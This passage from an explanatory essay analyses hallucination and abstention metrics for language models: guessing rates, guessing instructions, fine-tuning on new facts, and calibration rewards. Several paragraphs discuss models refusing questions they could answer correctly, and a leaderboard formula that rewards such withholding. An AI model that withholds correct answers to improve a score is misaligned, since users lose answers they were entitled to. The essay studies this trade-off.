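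guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026). It also reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026).

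A model's guessing rate depends both on how well it recognizes what it doesn't know and on how confident it has to be before it answers. A program that refuses every question has a guessing rate of 0% and no self-knowledge. The guessing rates alone therefore don't show that the Gemini models are far better at recognizing what they don't know.

Kalai and colleagues showed how much policy matters by asking GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions with and without an instruction to make its best guess.

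| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |

An instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's guessing rate from 25% to 98%, although its weights, and therefore its stored knowledge, stayed the same. The older o4-mini was more accurate without the instruction, but GPT-5-mini was ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%, when both models had to guess.

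The same results include better evidence of self-knowledge than the guessing rate. Without the instruction, about 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were right. The instruction led it to answer a further 61.7% of the questions, but the share of questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly 9% of the additional answers were right. The model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. It could have done this by detecting obscure questions, without registering which facts its weights held.

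Reasoning effort can also change how often a model guesses. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has a guessing rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Extra reasoning may lead the model to attempt questions it would otherwise decline.

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, and is much smaller than the leading models. A small model can get a low rate by refusing nearly every question, which is sensible if it has stored very little. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori, which a model that has learned no Māori can decline. A model that has learned some Māori has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

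We can learn little from the rate alone. Suppose a model would answer 50 of 100 questions correctly if it had to guess, and a confidence score separates those 50 from the others with an AUROC of 0.8. If the scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, changing only the cut-off reproduces all four published rates.

| Guessing rate | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
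| 59% | 47 | 31 | 22 |
| 50% | 45 | 27 | 28 |
| 11% | 29 | 8 | 63 |
| 4% | 19 | 3 | 78 |

In this example, lowering the rate from 59% to 4% removes 28 wrong answers and 28 right ones. The Gemini models may have a much better signal and lose far fewer right answers. To find out, researchers would have to make the models guess on the questions they declined, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

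The guessing rate also differs from the chance that a user receives a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and the remaining 9% partially or not at all. Its guessing rate is the wrong answers as a share of the 21% it doesn't get right, or about 57%. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly and guesses on a fifth of the rest has a lower guessing rate but gives more wrong answers, at 14%. The two models' guessing rates also cover different questions, and those that Fable 5.2 doesn't get right are probably harder on average.

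A model lowers its guessing rate when it refuses a question it could have answered, because the refusal adds to the denominator. If, in every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 correctly answered one that it now leaves unanswered, its rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or 60%. In Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, accuracy on these questions has a weight of 10% and the share of non-guesses a weight of 5%, so the extra correct answers would add 0.10 points for accuracy and take away 0.14 for guessing. Adding abstention to a leaderboard corrects one bad incentive, but this formula can reward a model for withholding correct answers. The net score doesn't have this problem, since a correct answer always raises it.

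Rates from different months may not be comparable either. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not mean that the newer model guesses more, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

### Fine-tuning on facts that a model lacks

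Training can weaken whatever tendency a model has to abstain when it lacks a fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on questions and answers, varying how many of the answers were facts it had not already stored. The model learned these new facts more slowly than the ones it already knew. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about facts it had stored before fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues summarize such training as first reducing hallucination and then increasing it, so it matters when developers stop.

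A plausible explanation is that training on a new fact rewards the model for giving a specific answer that its weights don't contain. The model can reduce its training loss by memorizing that answer, which usually takes many repetitions. It can also reduce the loss by becoming more likely to answer questions about unfamiliar subjects in general, including questions outside the training set. A set of answers that suits a large model could therefore teach a small one to guess, because the small model has stored fewer of the facts.

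### Training for abstention and its cost

The most direct remedy is to train a model to refuse questions it gets wrong, as Meta did with Llama 3. This works only to the extent that the model can recognize similar questions, which is why Cheang and colleagues achieved a refusal rate of 82% for unassociated errors but only 33% for associated ones.

Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to raise the score, can include the penalty for errors in that score. A penalty of 3 would train the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, while a penalty of 0 would train it to guess.

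Another approach keeps the answer and adds a stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer and a probability *q* that it was right. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its real chance of being right. For a birthday it had never stored, it should give any date and a confidence of about 0.3%. In their experiments, this improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

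A model can state low confidence in an answer and still give it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and be perfectly calibrated. Some users would ignore the warning, so in many settings it is better for the model to withhold the answer.

When a model's signal of its own ignorance is imperfect, withholding answers also loses some correct ones. As a rough measure, GPT-5-mini without the instruction to guess avoided about 73% of the wrong answers it gave when it had to guess, but it also withheld about 27% of the right ones. A similar loss of correct answers may explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6 in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Limited memory creates a related trade-off, because a model can accept fewer false claims if it gives up some true ones.

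A model can abstain more while withholding fewer right answers if it gets better at recognizing which answers are doubtful. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra guessed much less often without losing accuracy. If OpenAI had only raised the confidence required for an answer, accuracy should have dropped. Astra may be better at recognizing doubtful answers, or it may have stored enough additional facts to make up for the right answers it now withholds. A high accuracy score alone doesn't show how well a model abstains. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had yet recorded on these questions but guessed more than other leading models.

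The signal that controls a model's refusals determines which correct answers it withholds. If the model refuses when a name is unfamiliar, it will tend to refuse questions about obscure people, including the few whose dates of birth it has retained from a single obituary. Requiring names to be more familiar would prevent the model from inventing some birthdays for better-known people, but it would also make the model withhold more of the dates it has retained. A model that refuses before reasoning would also withhold facts that it could have recalled by reasoning first.
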